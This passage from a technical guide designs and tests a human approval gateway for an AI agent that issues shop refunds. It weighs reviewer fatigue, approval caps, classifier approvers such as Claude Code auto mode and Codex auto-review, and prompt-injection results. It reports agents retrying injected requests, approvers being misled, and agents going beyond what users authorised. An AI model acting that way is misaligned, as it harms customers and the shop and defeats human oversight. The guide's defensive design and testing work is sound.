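| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The confirmation page should show the combined effect of related calls, because a call can look harmless on its own. In the shop, if order 4417 has already had a refund of 40 euros, a request for another 60 should appear with "100 euros in total". The last improvement in the table is uncertain, since the adjusted 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

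Who writes the description of a request also affects automated approvers. When Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models, the models caught 30 percent of attacks if the agent wrote the description and 98 percent if trusted software built it from the call. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Approving on a second device made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted page on the same machine, so the shop can begin with a separate web page.

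### Fatigue and approval caps

An agent that is following an injected instruction can try again after a refusal. If a reviewer misses a bad request with probability m, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is:

```
1 − (1 − m)^n
```

If Carla misses one bad request in ten, five tries succeed with probability 41 percent and twenty with 88 percent. A cap of three requests, after which the gateway refuses without asking anyone, holds the figure to 27 percent. The cap works much less well if the reviewer misses more:

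| Chance of missing one bad request | 3 tries | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (assumed) | 27% | 41% | 88% |
| 24% (the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study) | 56% | 75% | over 99% |
| 86% (the testers in Anthropic's study, described below) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, because Carla may recognise a request she has just refused, or she may get tired and miss more. The gateway should merge identical requests. It should also count requests per customer per day, since a cap per conversation resets with each new conversation. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven runtimes for a limit on approval requests within a run, and none had one.

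Aljumaily and colleagues studied approval caps in a simulation with no human reviewers. They assumed a reviewer who at first catches 90 percent of bad requests and catches fewer as the workload and the number of repeated requests grow. The simulated agent was fully compromised and kept trying. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in taking a severe action, such as running a shell command or changing an equipment setting.

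| Requests allowed per task | Reviewer alone | Reviewer behind the task-bound monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 37% | 0% |
| 4 | 73% | 0% |
| 8 | 98% | 0% |
| No cap | 100% | 0% |

Without a cap, even a reviewer who never got tired let a severe action through in 93 percent of episodes. So the policy check has to prevent the worst actions, and the reviewer can supplement this check but not replace it.

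The reviewer's effect depends on which calls they see. With the monitor in place, asking the reviewer about only severe actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked them all. When the reviewer also saw less serious writes made after untrusted text had arrived, the share of attacks that succeeded, such as false reports allowed by the policy, fell from 23 to 9 percent. Requests to the reviewer rose from 0.31 to 0.57 per harmless task. All of these figures depend on the assumptions made about the reviewer.

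### Measured approval rates and automated approvers

In Anthropic's own data, human reviewers perform worse than the simulation assumed. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

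Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

The testers knew the company was evaluating them, and they might have been more careful on their own projects. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap.

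OpenAI reports a similar design for its coding agent Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a second agent that approves or refuses actions outside the sandbox. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses seven. On test cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent. They warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

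Automated approvers have trouble judging what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier used to approve or block the agent's actions missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. On ordinary traffic, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decisions.

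The developer Simon Willison criticises relying on such classifiers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests make people careless, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He had argued in March that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature, and that a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections deserves more trust.

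The evidence on prompt injection conflicts. A company that Anthropic commissioned made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The attempts came from 72 fixed scenarios that the testers had tuned against an older model, so they could not rule out a new attack. In late August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported the researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that he has an attack that works 80 percent of the time.

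These results do not justify letting a model confirm the shop's refunds in Carla's place. Coding agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, whereas the support desk might hold only ten refunds a day for her to confirm. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The order of the controls

An 80-euro refund passes through all the controls in this order:

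1. **Authorise.** The policy allows Ana to refund 80 euros on order 4417 if Carla confirms.
2. **Hold.** The gateway stores the call with its key and deadline, and tells the agent that the call is pending.
3. **Confirm.** Carla approves the stored call.
4. **Re-check.** The gateway checks the deadline, the policy version, Ana's and Carla's current rights, and the order's fraud status and earlier refunds.
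5. **Attach the key.** In one transaction, the gateway marks the approval as used and the refund as "sent", with the key from step 2.
6. **Dispatch.** The gateway sends the request to the payment service.
7. **Record.** The gateway stores the result, adds Carla's name to the audit log and tells Ana.

The re-check is necessary because hours may pass before Carla answers. A colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime, or Ana may have left the EU team. If the policy version has changed, the approval no longer counts and Carla has to decide again, even if the rule that changed is unrelated to the refund. A colleague's refund can still arrive between the re-check and the dispatch, so the payment service itself has to prevent refunds from exceeding the order's total.

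The gateway marks the approval as used before it sends the request. If it waited for the reply, a crash after the payment would leave the approval unused even though the customer already had the money. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also mark the approval first, and in their system it stays used even if the tool fails.

The gateway can crash after any of these steps:

| Crash | Stored state | Paid so far | What the restart must do |
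|---|---|---|---|
| After authorising | None | 0 euros | Nothing. If the agent proposes the refund again, the policy check runs again |
| After the hold | Waiting | 0 euros | Show Carla the same hold with the original deadline |
| After Carla's click, before the gateway saves it | Waiting | 0 euros | Ask Carla again |
| After saving the approval | Approved | 0 euros | Run the re-check |
| After the re-check | Approved | 0 euros | Repeat the re-check, because rights may have changed |
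| After attaching the key | Sent | 0 euros | Check rights and resend with the stored key |
| After dispatch, before the reply | Sent | 0 or 80 euros | Check rights and resend with the stored key |
| After the reply, before recording | Sent | 80 euros | Check rights and resend with the stored key |
| After recording | Paid | 80 euros | Tell Ana and send nothing |

In all three "sent" rows, the restarted gateway finds the same record, so it has to do the same thing in each case. It must not ask Carla again, because a new hold would have a new key and the customer could receive 160 euros. The deadline no longer applies. If the gateway marked the refund as expired, it would report that nothing had happened when the customer might already have the money.

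The gateway should mark the refund "unknown" and hand it to an authorised person if the rights check fails before resending, or if the outage lasted so long that the payment service may have deleted the idempotency key. The check for earlier refunds must exclude this one, or the gateway could treat its own payment as a colleague's.

### Testing the confirmation step

The tester uses the test copy of the shop and judges each case by the effect ledger. Each case starts with an 80-euro refund on hold.

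| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Carla approves and nothing else changes | One refund of 80 euros |
| Changed arguments | After the approval, changes the stored amount to 90 euros, then in a second run the order number | Refused |
| Expired approval | Has Carla approve in time, but stops the gateway until the deadline has passed | Refused |
| Reused approval | After the payment, presents the same approval with a second identical call | Refused, 80 euros in total |
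| Wrong approver | Has Ana approve, then Ben, then the agent's own account | Still on hold |
| Answer in the chat | Types "yes" to the agent, then sends the call with confirm=true | Still on hold |
| Rights revoked | After the approval, removes Ana from the EU team, then in a second run takes away Carla's role | Refused |
| Order changed | Puts the order under fraud review while the call waits | Refused |
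| Silent approver | Lets the deadline pass | Denied, and Ana receives a message |
| Double click | Has Carla click "approve" in two browser windows at once | One refund of 80 euros |
| Conflicting answers | Has two team leads approve and refuse at the same moment | One final decision, and both see it |
| Cap | Sends a fourth request for the same customer | Refused without a message to Carla |

The tester also stops the gateway at each point in the crash table and checks the ledger after the restart. The tests with simultaneous clicks are important even if the approval code is backed by a proof. Agenra's proof that each approval permits at most one call, for example, assumes the system handles approvals and calls one at a time.

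Runs with the real model show how the agent behaves while it waits. It should tell Ana that the refund is pending and should not propose smaller refunds to get around the hold. In *DelegationBench*, some models asked for approval again after receiving it, which would add to Carla's workload.

The shop can also test its reviewers by occasionally placing a made-up request among the real ones, such as a refund for an order that never existed, and counting how often a team lead approves it. These requests must not be able to reach the payment service. If the team leads approve 3 of 30, the estimated miss rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percent. At a miss rate of 27 percent, at least one of three bad requests would be approved 61 percent of the time.
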